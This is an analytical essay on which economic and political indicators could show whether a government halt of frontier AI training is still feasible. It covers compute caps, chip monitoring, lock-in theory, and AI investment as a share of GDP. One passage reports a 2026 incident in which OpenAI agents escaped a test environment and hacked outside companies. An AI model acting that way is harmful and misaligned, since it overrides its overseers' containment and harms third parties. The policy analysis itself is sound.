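# Indicators for tracking how quickly the window for halting frontier AI is closing

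## What a halt to frontier AI would involve and why it may become harder

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of training their successors. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to stop that work, mainly because they expect it to produce systems that outperform people at everything and that nobody can control. A halt is a government-imposed stop to frontier AI development. One state could order one alone or several could do so under an agreement, but no government has ordered one.

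Many who want a halt think it will get harder as economies, governments and armed forces come to depend on AI. They use the word "window" for the period in which a government that wanted a halt could still carry one out. The window could close for technical reasons, or because a halt had become politically infeasible, meaning that no government could adopt one and keep it in force even if its leaders judged the danger serious. The usual explanation for political infeasibility is entrenchment, the degree to which a halt would hurt an economy, state or military that also contains groups able to resist one. Nobody can observe entrenchment directly, so tracking it requires indicators, which are regularly published numbers, such as AI investment or lobbying spending, that serve as signs of it. How useful those numbers are depends first on what exactly a government would be stopping.

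### The regime that Barnett assumes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research organization whose staff think that building superintelligence with present methods would probably be catastrophic, has described a halt in detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. *The Closing Window* (2026), by their co-author Peter Barnett, uses a regime of that kind as its test case and examines how governments might lose the ability to impose it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its governance research calls this ability to monitor and restrict AI development an "off switch".

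A halt would target large training runs because training is much easier to find and stop than inference, the running of a finished model for its users. A developer trains a model once, by running an enormous number of calculations on specialized chips. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. Governments might prefer to ban dangerous AI directly, but according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), people understand the dangers too poorly for such a ban to work at present, so governments have to restrict large training runs instead.

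The central rule is a cap on training compute, the total number of calculations in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Scher and colleagues propose prohibiting runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Under this cap, nobody could lawfully train another model at the scale of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which they estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

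To enforce the cap, governments would locate existing AI chips and move every sizeable cluster into monitored data centers. Scher and colleagues set the threshold at the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, or roughly $500,000 of hardware in 2025. Inspectors, and eventually tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips themselves, would check that operators were running existing models and not training new ones. Governments would also track new chips from the factory. Barnett considers this the easier part, since a small number of plants make virtually all high-end AI chips.

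A cap alone would become less effective over time, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute. Scher and colleagues use a historical rate at which the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, while Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. At the lower rate, a capability that today needs a training run at the 10²⁴ FLOP cap would need only 10²² FLOP in a little over four years, and so would escape monitoring. At the higher rate, this would take about thirteen months. The regime therefore also restricts research that raises general-purpose capabilities and research on distributed training, which spreads one training run over many small sites. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think it is unavoidable here.

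The last element of a halt is international verification. If only the United States halted, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, by one estimate. Each state would therefore want proof that its rivals had stopped too, including at military sites. Barnett cites as a precedent the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mutual distrust. He doesn't think world leaders would accept the equivalent for AI today, and Scher and colleagues also say the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist.

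### Training halt and full shutdown

Barnett's regime is a training halt. It forbids training more capable models but lets people keep using existing ones. A full shutdown would also switch off existing frontier models.

A training halt and a full shutdown would hurt different people. Under a training halt, a software firm that relies on today's models keeps them and loses only the better model it expected next year. The immediate losers are those who have already paid for that better model, such as AI developers, data-center builders and their lenders. Barnett notes that large investments, including the current data-center buildout, are based on the expectation of continued progress. Under a full shutdown, everyone who uses the models loses them at once, and the harm depends on how quickly they can go back to doing the work another way. Adoption figures therefore help considerably in estimating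 the losses from a full shutdown but only a little for a training halt, while investment figures matter for both.

A training halt can end up restricting the use of existing models too, though. If governments do not trust the monitoring that separates training from inference, Barnett's last resort is to power off or disconnect the chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it, which "would eliminate the economic benefits of continued inference". And if someone has already trained a model that is dangerous to run, governments would have to police inference as well as training, even on quite small clusters. Dependence on existing models is therefore only a minor obstacle to a training halt that comes early and has working monitoring, but a larger one if the halt comes late.

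### Four ways to lose the option

Barnett lists fifteen developments that could cost governments the option of restraint, in four groups, and rates how reversible each one is.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware spreads | Subversion of chip monitoring | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | None |
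| Compute caps stop working | None | Distributed training; failure of research limits | Algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling |
| Dangerous models already exist | None | None | Development of such models; their release; release of autonomous models |
| Politics turns against a halt | AI company influence; refusal of international verification; weak deterrence and enforcement | Societal dependence and public support; geopolitical change | None |

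Inference scaling, in the second row, means running a model for longer to get better results, as current "reasoning" models do. It adds capability without a new training run. Every entry in the third row is bleak because model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are easy to copy. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, and ordinary training already spreads many copies across many chips. A developer could delete a model in good faith and still be unable to prove it to a rival state.

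The political group, by contrast, contains three of Barnett's four "reversible" ratings and none of his "almost impossible" ones. He rates societal dependence "difficult" and company influence "reversible". That ordering is plausible, since a legislature can turn against an industry faster than a country can rebuild the routines it has handed to software, but the ratings are one researcher's judgments on a three-step scale and are not derived from data. In his chart of how the pathways interact, dependence and company influence each make the other worse.

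Statistics on investment, adoption, defense contracts and lobbying bear on this fourth group. Reassuring figures would show that a halt was still politically possible, but almost nothing about the other three groups. Even if AI mattered little to the economy and no lobby defended it, a unanimous agreement among governments to stop could fail if somebody had already posted the weights of a catastrophically dangerous model online. Technical changes can also make a halt politically harder. Distributed training and untracked chips, for instance, make verification more intrusive, so states are more likely to refuse it. Barnett advises acting early on all four groups because he thinks nobody can see the points of no return in advance.

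### Collingridge and lock-in

The worry is much older than current AI. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, wrote in 1980, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once the need is plain, he added, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming". This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. The writer Evgeny Morozov chose the passage for Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012).

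Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people tend to cite Collingridge's dilemma and skip the rest of his work. That work includes the idea of "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. Collingridge identified four features that raise it: long lead times, large units, capital intensity and dependence on specialized infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. Frontier data centers have at least the last three features. He also thought competition between firms or states made correction harder, because rivals race to optimize one path and stop looking at others.

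Advocates of an early halt rely on the second half of Collingridge's dilemma. The first half weakens their case, because it implies that nobody knows enough about a technology's harms early on to justify controlling it. Scher and colleagues answer that developers cannot reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, so governments should set conservative limits rather than risk overshooting. This shifts the burden of proof, and someone who doubts the danger has little reason to accept that shift. Collingridge himself wanted decision-makers to keep options open, prefer choices with low fixed costs and proceed in small steps, which is closer to Barnett's near-term proposals (track the chips, build monitoring tools) than to an immediate halt.

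Economists and political scientists later explained why change gets harder. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modeled people choosing between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. In this model, chance early events can lock an economy into one technology, possibly an inferior one, and ordinary taxes or subsidies will not easily shift it. Railways are a simple example. A track gauge is worth more to each railway as more of its neighbors use it, according to *Path Dependence*, a reference article on economic history.

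Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, applied the argument to politics using an example from probability theory. An urn starts with one red and one black ball. Each time a ball is drawn at random, it is returned with another of the same color. The first draw moves the red share from 50% to either 67% or 33%. When the urn holds a hundred balls, half of them red, the next draw moves the share by only about half a percentage point. In such a process, early events matter much more than late ones, and leaving a path gets harder the further one goes along it. Pierson thought politics was especially prone to this, partly because its formal institutions resist change and people in authority can use their power to entrench their advantage.

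Carbon lock-in is the nearest precedent for the AI case, because governments failed to act on a danger they already knew about. *Understanding carbon lock-in* (Unruh, 2000) attributes this failure to a "techno-institutional complex", in which fossil-fuel technologies, the firms that run them and the public bodies that govern them had grown up together and reinforced one another. *Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis and colleagues) adds that high capital costs and long-lived infrastructure make energy systems unusually prone to entrenchment. This second point applies less well to AI, since AI chips go out of date far sooner than power stations do.

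This literature explains how lock-in develops but gives no threshold. Unruh built no formal model and described lock-in as persistent, not permanent. His cases and Arthur's also concern switching between rival technologies, such as gasoline cars and their steam and electric competitors, whereas a training halt would keep the current technology and stop its improvement. Feedback can also work against lock-in. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes scenarios in which society slides toward AI catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and expects countermobilization to make some trajectories branch or reverse.

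### Whether an early halt is easier

The pause advocate MichaelDickens (2026) states the timing claim most plainly in a forum post, *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*. He is answering people who would wait to pause until AI can do most jobs as well as skilled humans. By then, he argues, the money at stake will be enormous and industry lobbyists will fight any pause: "It seems hard to pause when the economic incentive to continue is so great." He also argues that AI that speeds up safety research will speed up capabilities research too, perhaps to the point where one person in a garage can do it unnoticed. He adds that developers who plan to stop at the last moment will be under too much pressure to judge the moment well, and that old plans may no longer work in a society that AI has already transformed.

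Only the first of these concerns the kind of entrenchment that economic statistics could measure. Barnett makes the same point more cautiously, writing that as AI spreads through the economy, the military and daily life, "the most salient costs of restraining further development will grow". But Barnett also expects job losses and misuse to offset some of the public's support for AI, and MichaelDickens allows that unemployment might create enough political will to outweigh the economic incentive. If he is right, rising adoption could make a halt harder or easier, depending on who loses by it.

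Some opponents of a pause agree that AI will account for more and more of economic growth, but see this as a reason not to halt AI as well as an obstacle to halting it. Pause advocates often present themselves as friends of technology and growth who make a single exception for AI, and these opponents argue that the exception becomes less credible as AI's share of growth rises. Simple growth models imply that AI able to substitute for human labor could raise growth rates tenfold or more. Stopping it would then come close to stopping technological progress as a whole, much as a pause on electricity in 1880 would have done. AI's share of growth therefore can't show whether a government wants to halt AI but is unable to, or has chosen not to because it thinks the growth is worth the risk.

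Part of the disagreement depends on whether a halt would stop only training or also shut down existing models. Some defenders of a pause reply that existing models would go on raising growth for years after training stopped, as firms adapted them to robotics and other work. Their opponents doubt this and point out that limits on chips would slow robotics too. If the defenders are right, more of AI's contribution to growth would survive a training halt and be lost only in a full shutdown.

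## Choosing what to measure: cost, replaceability and organized resistance

No statistical office publishes a figure for political infeasibility, so anyone who wants to track it has to break it into parts. A simple inequality is one way to do this. A government can adopt a halt while

D × S > C × R

D is the danger that leaders perceive, measured as the largest loss they would accept to remove it, so that it shares a unit with C, the immediate cost of the halt. S is a weight for public support. It equals 1 when the public is indifferent, more when voters want a halt and less when they oppose one. R is a weight for how concentrated and organized the halt's losers are. It equals 1 when they are scattered and rises as they become fewer, richer and better organized.

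Suppose leaders would accept a loss of $600 billion, the public is indifferent, and a halt would cost $400 billion. If that cost is spread thinly across everyone, R is 1 and the halt can pass, because 600 exceeds 400. If it falls on a dozen large companies with good lobbyists, R might be 2, which raises the right-hand side to 800, and the halt fails even though the danger and the cost are the same. These numbers are invented. Because there is no accepted method for estimating S or R, we can't use the inequality to determine whether a halt is feasible today, but it can help us sort evidence.

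The inequality has to hold for as long as the halt lasts. That may get harder with time, because a halt that works also prevents the frightening incidents that kept D high. But C may also fall as investors and workers move to other things.

### What anyone can observe

Nobody can observe leaders' private estimates of danger, and their speeches and reactions to accidents are poor substitutes. D also tends to move in jumps. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes one such jump in the summer of 2026. OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development, and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said he had discussed the need for this with White House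 officials.

Axios also reported that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to AI and that a record one-third of US wealth depended on the same shares. Perceived danger and potential cost were therefore both high. Someone watching only the stock market would have thought the window was closing, while the petition alone would have suggested the opposite. Investment, adoption and lobbying figures all belong on the right-hand side of the inequality, so even perfect figures could not show that a halt had become infeasible.

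Polls measure stated public support, but not whether the issue would change people's votes. S also depends partly on those who would lose from restraint. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against it and perhaps to use their own systems to sway public opinion. He cites a documented case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked critics. An organized industry can therefore lower S as well as raise R.

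Economic data capture only part of C, because some of the cost has no price, such as the fear that a country halting alone would hand the lead to China. An agreement that also bound China would remove much of that cost. The inequality uses the immediate cost because leaders would have to defend it, even if the risks of continuing outweigh it, as Barnett thinks they probably would. C is higher for a full shutdown than for a training halt.

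For R, a useful classification is James Q. Wilson's, which sorts policies by whether their costs and benefits are concentrated or diffuse, as his former student Paul Quirk recalls in The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* (2012). Wilson called policies with concentrated costs and diffuse benefits "entrepreneurial". Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* gives the closing of loopholes as an example. A training halt would also fit this category, since few people would lose immediately and everyone else would gain some safety. Once most people use AI, a full shutdown would be closer to what Wilson called majoritarian politics, where both costs and benefits are diffuse. Wider adoption could therefore both raise C and lower R, though voters who relied on AI would probably also lower S.

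Public choice theory, which treats politicians and lobbies as self-interested, explains why concentration matters. Legislators want reelection, and interest groups can supply votes and campaign money. Wansley (2015) summarizes the theory's claim that the strongest groups are concentrated and wealthy, but argues that regulators facing such groups sometimes do best to "fight fire with fire". By that logic, what matters is the balance between a halt's organized losers and its organized winners, who might include occupations that expect AI to replace them. Parts of the industry might not resist. The employees who signed the 2026 petition thought slowing down alone would be too damaging for any company, so they wanted a restriction that would also bind its rivals.

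Quirk also points out that Wilson's scheme, like the inequality, leaves out whether an issue divides liberals from conservatives, which he considers the most important thing to know about a policy in a polarized era. If AI became a partisan issue, a halt could become much easier or harder to pass even if investment and adoption stayed the same.

### Five questions about the losers and their losses

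C and R are still too broad to measure directly. Breaking them down gives five questions for judging an indicator:

1. **Size:** how much money, output or work depends on the activity?
2. **Replaceability:** how hard would it be to do the same job another way?
3. **Speed:** how soon after a halt would people feel the loss?
4. **Incidence:** who would bear it?
5. **Blocking power:** could those people prevent or reverse the decision?

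Size, replaceability and speed determine C, while incidence and blocking power determine R.

Most of the candidate indicators measure size, either in dollars (investment and revenue figures) or in users (adoption surveys). Data on stock and bond holdings help show incidence, because they identify whose savings would fall in a halt. Lobbying and election spending are relevant to blocking power, as are defense contracts, since generals who rely on a system can object directly to the head of government. Data on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and payment systems, could show replaceability and speed, but very little of it exists.

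Even in finance, little is known about how easily firms could replace AI services. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organization. Its report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), found that a large majority collected data on AI adoption. A few asked firms which AI applications were critical, relying mostly on the firms' own judgment. The report found "not much evidence" that anyone was studying in depth how easily firms could replace AI services. If bank supervisors, who can compel firms to answer, lack this information, it is unlikely to exist for the rest of the economy.

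### Why size is a poor guide to cost

Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that when an industry's productivity falls slightly in an efficient economy, total output falls by that percentage multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of GDP. Economists now use this as a standard rule. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) gives an example in which a 10% fall in the productivity of a technology that accounts for 20% of spending lowers total output by 2%. If the rule held for a halt, AI revenue as a share of GDP would be nearly enough to estimate the halt's cost.

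The rule is only an approximation for small changes, however. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2017) compares Walmart with electricity production. Each has sales of about 4% of US GDP, so Hulten's theorem implies that equal shocks to the two would do equal damage. But a large loss of electricity would be much worse, because little else can replace it. When something hard to replace becomes scarce, its price rises sharply and buyers spend a larger share of their income on it, so each further loss hurts more. In the paper's estimates, including this effect raises the damage from the 1970s oil shocks from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output.

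An economy-wide figure for replaceability would also need to be broken down by industry. In the model of *Sector-Specific Substitution and the Effect of Sectoral Shocks* (2025), differences between industries in how easily they can switch inputs change how a shock spreads. In a halt to AI, it would matter whether the firms that can't do without it are advertising agencies or hospitals.

The type of replacement also matters. Baqaee and Farhi note that firms within an industry can usually stand in for one another, while whole industries usually can't. If one AI vendor fails, its customers can switch to a competitor, but a full shutdown would remove all the competitors. The Financial Stability Board suggests comparing the cost and performance of widely used AI services as a measure of substitutability. That would help a supervisor who is worried about one vendor failing, but it would be of little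 use for estimating the cost of a full shutdown.

Hulten's theorem also leaves out speed, because it describes the economy after it has fully adjusted. A government that halted frontier AI would have to survive the months of adjustment. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that an organization with the authority and physical access to switch a system off can still find it hard to do so if it has no workable alternative. They list dependence and independent fallback capacity as separate factors but offer no way to calibrate either. A bank whose backup for one frontier model is another frontier model would have no fallback if all frontier models were shut down.

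An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Two economies each have a GDP of $1 trillion and spend $10 billion a year on AI services. In both, firms use AI to process invoices, insurance claims and customs forms, and $100 billion of annual output depends on that paperwork.

Two economies that each spend 1% of GDP on AI could lose very different amounts in a full shutdown. In one, firms have kept their old staff and software and can return to their old procedures within a week. If the shutdown stopped all AI-dependent output for that week, the loss would be about $1.9 billion, or 0.2% of GDP. In the other, firms have dismissed the staff and scrapped the software, and they need six months to rebuild. If they kept half of the AI-dependent output going in the meantime, they would lose $25 billion, or 2.5% of GDP, which is 13 times as much. A training halt would not cause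 either loss.

Spending can't distinguish the two economies because competition between vendors largely determines what firms pay. Even a firm that would cope badly without AI will not pay one vendor much more than a rival charges. And if the price of AI fell by 90% and the second economy used five times as much, its spending would halve while its dependence grew. A better measure would be how long firms need to return to working without AI. They could find out by switching their AI systems off for a day and recording what stopped.

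### Tests for a good indicator

A number can be relevant and still be a bad indicator. The Financial Stability Board advises authorities to collect data that are relevant, representative, consistently defined and timely, without burdening firms too much. Five tests adapt this advice to tracking how quickly the window for halting frontier AI is closing.

- **Schedule:** someone publishes the number at regular intervals.
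- **Stable definition:** it counts the same thing each time. This is harder than it sounds. The Board found that when firms buy an AI model and modify it, some report it as a third party's and others as their own.
- **Known lag:** readers can tell how old the information is. In UK finance, third parties supplied 17% of AI uses in a 2022 survey and 33% in a 2024 one. Anyone still relying on the older survey just before the new one appeared would have understated the share by almost half.
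- **Hard to game:** interested parties can't easily move it. AI companies gain from looking too big to stop, and campaigners gain from showing that time is running out, so both have reason to repeat the largest investment plan that anyone has announced.
- **Clear direction:** readers know whether a rise makes a halt harder or easier.

The ratings below are rough judgments based on how people produce each number. They apply to the United States, except in the last row.

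| Candidate | Questions it addresses | Schedule | Stable definition | Known lag | Hard to game | Clear direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment (capex) | Size, incidence | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| AI revenue | Size | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Market and credit exposure | Size, incidence | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Adoption | Size | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
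| Critical infrastructure | Replaceability, speed | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Defense contracts | Size, blocking power | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Lobbying and election spending | Blocking power | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| China's dependence | Mostly size | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |

Capex is a good indicator because listed companies report it every quarter, although the totals include spending unrelated to AI. Revenue is a weaker one because privately held developers can choose when to disclose a run rate and how to calculate it. Rising adoption does not clearly show that the window is closing, because it could also provoke a backlash over jobs. Lobbying spending is ambiguous too, because an industry may spend more when it feels threatened and less when it is sure of its allies.

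Critical infrastructure does badly on the tests, but it is the only candidate indicator that addresses replaceability and speed directly. Choosing indicators only for their quality would therefore leave out much of what determines C, and scaling and weighting the other indicators could not recover that information. An inexpensive improvement would be to add a question to an existing survey, asking firms how long they would need to do their most important AI-assisted task without AI. Some members of the Financial Stability Board recommended cutting surveys down to a few high-value questions, and one authority credited simple questions for its very high response rate. The US Census Bureau already asks firms about AI in a survey that it publishes every two weeks. The answers would be guesses, since few firms are likely to have tried working without AI, but they would at least be about replaceability.

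## Measuring AI investment and revenue against GDP

AI investment has the best data of all the candidate indicators, yet published figures for its share of US GDP range from under 1% to more than 3%. The analysts mostly agree on the facts, but they count different kinds of spending over different periods, and some divide worldwide spending by US GDP.

### Choosing the spending, the GDP and the period

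The first step is to choose which spending to count. The easiest total to find is the capex of the large cloud firms, or hyperscalers. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a Brookings Institution paper, adds up capex for Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. The total rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, and projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion. These figures include the five firms' spending worldwide.

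Another option is to measure investment in AI data centers inside the United States, whoever builds them. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that one gigawatt of AI data center costs about $41 billion, roughly two-thirds of it for computing equipment. He expects developers to complete 183 gigawatts by 2032 and a further 118 gigawatts later. These projections imply $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63% of GDP a year. Most of this money is still unspent, so the figure is mainly a forecast.

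The narrowest option is to count only US spending above the pre-boom trend. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, does this in three parts:

1. It takes official figures for business investment in computers and peripheral equipment, extends the 2015–2022 trend in their share of GDP, and attributes everything above that line to AI.
2. It adds the Census Bureau's figure for data-center construction.
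3. It adds its own estimate of networking equipment. This starts from the sales and market share of Arista, a maker of network switches, and assumes that 70% of the world market is in the United States.

The result is about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. The trend line is the weakest part of this method. If firms bought fewer ordinary office computers during the boom than the trend implies, Epoch AI's figure is too low, and if they bought more, it is too high.

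The second step is to divide the spending by the right GDP. Spending inside the United States should be divided by US GDP and worldwide capex by world GDP, but analysts usually divide worldwide capex by US GDP as well. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, does this for the asset manager Apollo and gets 1.4% for 2025. If 70% of the money stayed in the United States, as Epoch AI assumes for networking, the US part was about 1% of US GDP. The same worldwide capex was less than 0.4% of world GDP. Dividing worldwide capex by US GDP makes some sense for estimating how much a halt would cost American companies, since the US government could forbid them to build abroad too, but it is misleading as a measure of how much US output depends on AI.

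The third step is to state the period a figure covers and whether the money has already been spent. In February 2026, Apollo expected hyperscaler capex of about $646 billion for the year, or 2% of GDP (Edwards 2026, *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*). A paper summarized in Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* puts the 2026 figure at $755 billion. By September, Van Nieuwerburgh's figure was over $800 billion, or about 2.4% of a GDP of roughly $33 trillion. The September forecast is almost a quarter higher than the February one, but both cover 2026, so the difference is not year-over-year growth.

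Annual and quarterly figures are also easy to confuse. US statistical agencies usually scale quarterly figures up to a full year before publishing them, while companies report what they spent in the quarter. Analysts therefore have to multiply company figures by four before comparing them with official ones. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) puts US exports of computer services at an annual rate of $82 billion in late 2025. *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026), written for the bank ING, puts them at "around $22bn annualised" in mid-2026, but that number is probably for a single quarter.

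| Source | Spending counted | Period | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | US data centers, above trend | First quarter of 2026 | About 0.8% |
| Slok | Hyperscalers' worldwide capex | 2025 | 1.4% |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | Hyperscalers' worldwide capex | 2026, projected | About 2.4% |
| Slok | Hyperscalers' worldwide capex | 2027–2029, forecast | About 3% a year |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | All US AI data centers and their power supply | 2025–2032, mostly forecast | 3.6% a year |

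Totals that cover several years do not fit into such a table, because nobody can convert them into annual shares of GDP without a yearly breakdown. Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions*, for example, cites estimates of $4 trillion to $8 trillion over five years and describes its work as a set of scenarios, not a forecast.

The narrow figure is the better guide to how much output the US would lose in a halt, while worldwide capex better reflects how much money the companies have at stake. I would track both as separate series.

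### Comparisons with the telecom and housing booms

A share of GDP is hard to interpret alone, so AI investment is usually compared with earlier investment booms. Slok compares it with US telecom investment, which peaked at 1.2% of GDP in 2000, and housing investment, which peaked at 6.6% in 2005. The 3% he reports for AI in 2027 to 2029 is more than twice the telecom peak and less than half the housing peak. Hyperscaler capex would rise by 2.5 percentage points of GDP between 2023 and 2027, more than the 2.2 for housing and 0.4 for telecoms. AI investment would also grow faster, by about 0.85 points a year between 2025 and 2027, against 0.5 for housing at its fastest and 0.15 for telecoms.

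The comparison is flawed because the housing and telecom figures cover only investment in the United States, while the hyperscaler figures include spending abroad. If 70% of hyperscaler investment is in the United States, the 2025 figure falls to about 1% of GDP, which puts it below the telecom peak instead of above it. The 2027 forecast falls from 3.1% to about 2.2%, still well above the peak.

Van Nieuwerburgh also compares AI with older booms. Railroads absorbed 2.2% of GDP a year in the late 1800s, and the interstate highways and the telecom expansion a little more than 1% each, according to CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*. His 3.6% for AI is larger than any of these, but it is a forecast rather than a historical figure, and it has changed a lot. Columbia Business School, where he teaches, earlier gave his estimate as 2.8%. In October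 2026, EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* reported a Columbia model with nearly $9 trillion of investment, after allowing for canceled and smaller projects. On the same GDP path, that would be about 3.2% a year.

Mint's *The AI build-out is becoming the biggest economic bet in US history* says the economy has never been "so dependent on the build-out of a single industry," but that is true only if housing doesn't count as an industry.

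The housing bust is also the best warning of what a sudden stop in investment can do. Slok notes that housing investment fell from 6.2% of GDP in early 2006 to 3.0% in late 2008, and he blames this fall for the severity of the Great Recession. The much smaller telecom bust came with a mild recession. A halt that cut AI investment quickly would be more like the housing bust in speed, though not yet in size.

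### From share of GDP to share of growth

Newspapers often report AI's contribution to growth instead of its share of GDP, but the two can move in opposite directions. A component's contribution to growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its own growth rate. If AI investment is 1% of GDP and grows by 50%, it adds half a percentage point to growth. If it is 3% of GDP and grows by 2%, it adds only 0.06 points. If AI investment settles at 3% of GDP from 2027 to 2029, as Slok's forecasts imply, it would add almost nothing to growth in 2028, but a halt that year would still mean cutting twice as much spending as one in 2025.

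GDP measures production inside a country, so statisticians subtract imports from total spending. Carpinelli and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy, estimate that equipping a data center costs about $4.5 million per rack of AI servers, including $3 million for the rack itself. If an American company installs a rack assembled in Mexico, US investment rises by $4.5 million and imports rise by $3 million. US GDP therefore rises by only about $1.5 million, mostly for the building, wiring and cooling.

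Subtracting imports reduces technology investment's contribution to US growth in the first quarter of 2025 from more than one percentage point to almost 0.3 points. The corrected contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. Carpinelli and colleagues put the average at about 20% of growth over the nine months, although a simple average of their quarterly figures gives closer to 15%. They also warn that official statistics may miss part of the value that American chip designers earn on hardware made abroad, in which case subtracting imports overcorrects.

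Published estimates disagree mostly because they treat imports and software differently and cover different periods. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, produced the most famous figure, 92% of GDP growth, by counting all information-processing equipment and software and subtracting no imports. The IMF's estimate for 2025, cited in Observer (2026), is half a percentage point, which is between a fifth and a quarter of that year's US growth of a little over 2%.

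| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | Information-processing equipment and software, imports included | 92% of growth in demand |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters of 2025 | Technology investment, net of imports | About 20% of growth |
| Pantheon Macroeconomics, in Edwards | First three quarters of 2025 | AI-related sectors | 0.3 points out of 2.5 (12%) |
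| IMF, in Observer | 2025 | AI-related technology investment | 0.5 points |
| Knightley, broad | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Information processing, software and data centers, imports included | 50% of growth |
| Knightley, core | Same | Computers and software, imports included | 44% of growth |
| Knightley, net | Same | Core measure, net of imports | 36% of growth |

Knightley considers the last of these the fairest and rounds it down to a third, because some of the computers and software are unrelated to AI. His figure is higher than the IMF's partly because it covers a later year, when companies were spending more. He also credits AI with most of the growth in software investment, which is generous.

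AI's contribution to GDP growth is better measured in percentage points than as a share of growth. A contribution of 0.6 points would be 20% of growth in an economy growing at 3% and 60% in one growing at 1%, so AI's share can rise just because the rest of the economy slowed down. The share is also meaningless when the economy shrinks, as it did in the first quarter of 2025.

Percentage-point contributions to GDP growth are a poor guide to the effect of a halt. They measure what would happen if AI investment stopped growing, while a halt might eliminate much of it. On the forecasts above, the US part of hyperscaler capex would be about 2.2% of GDP in 2027. If half of it goes on imports, losing all of it would directly reduce US output by roughly 1.1% of GDP. A halt to training alone would reduce output by less, since companies would still want some new data centers to run existing models.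 Both losses are far smaller than the fall in output during the 2020 lockdowns, but neither includes the knock-on effects on wages, credit or share prices. Knightley thinks that gains in household wealth since late 2022 have added about 0.44% of GDP to consumer spending, though he counts the whole rise in households' financial assets, and only part of that rise can be due to AI.

Other countries would bear the other half of the loss. American companies import most of their servers from Mexico and Vietnam, and Asian factories make most of the chips. Subtracting imports is therefore appropriate when estimating the cost to the United States, but it understates the cost of an international halt, which those countries would also have to accept.

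Analysts also disagree about whether other investment would replace AI spending after a halt. Edwards reports that US investment in other equipment fell by 17% in the last quarter of 2025, and an analyst at Pantheon called the decline "worryingly broad-based". On that reading, AI spending is hiding a weak economy, which a halt would expose. Knightley thinks AI spending has "effectively cannibalised" other business investment, which fell year on year for six quarters in a row. If he is right, a halt would free electricians, power and credit for other projects, and some of the loss would be temporary. The national accounts can't settle this, because AI investment would be strong and other investment weak under either explanation.

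### What customers actually pay

Revenue is closer than investment to what AI users would lose in a full shutdown, but it is harder to measure. AI developers often announce a run rate, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. A fast-growing company's run rate can be far above its revenue in any actual year.

Anthropic's listing documents, which it filed in autumn 2026, allow a proper comparison. The company had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter and $33.24 billion over nine months, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Its revenue for the whole of 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). From these figures one can calculate three quite different ratios:

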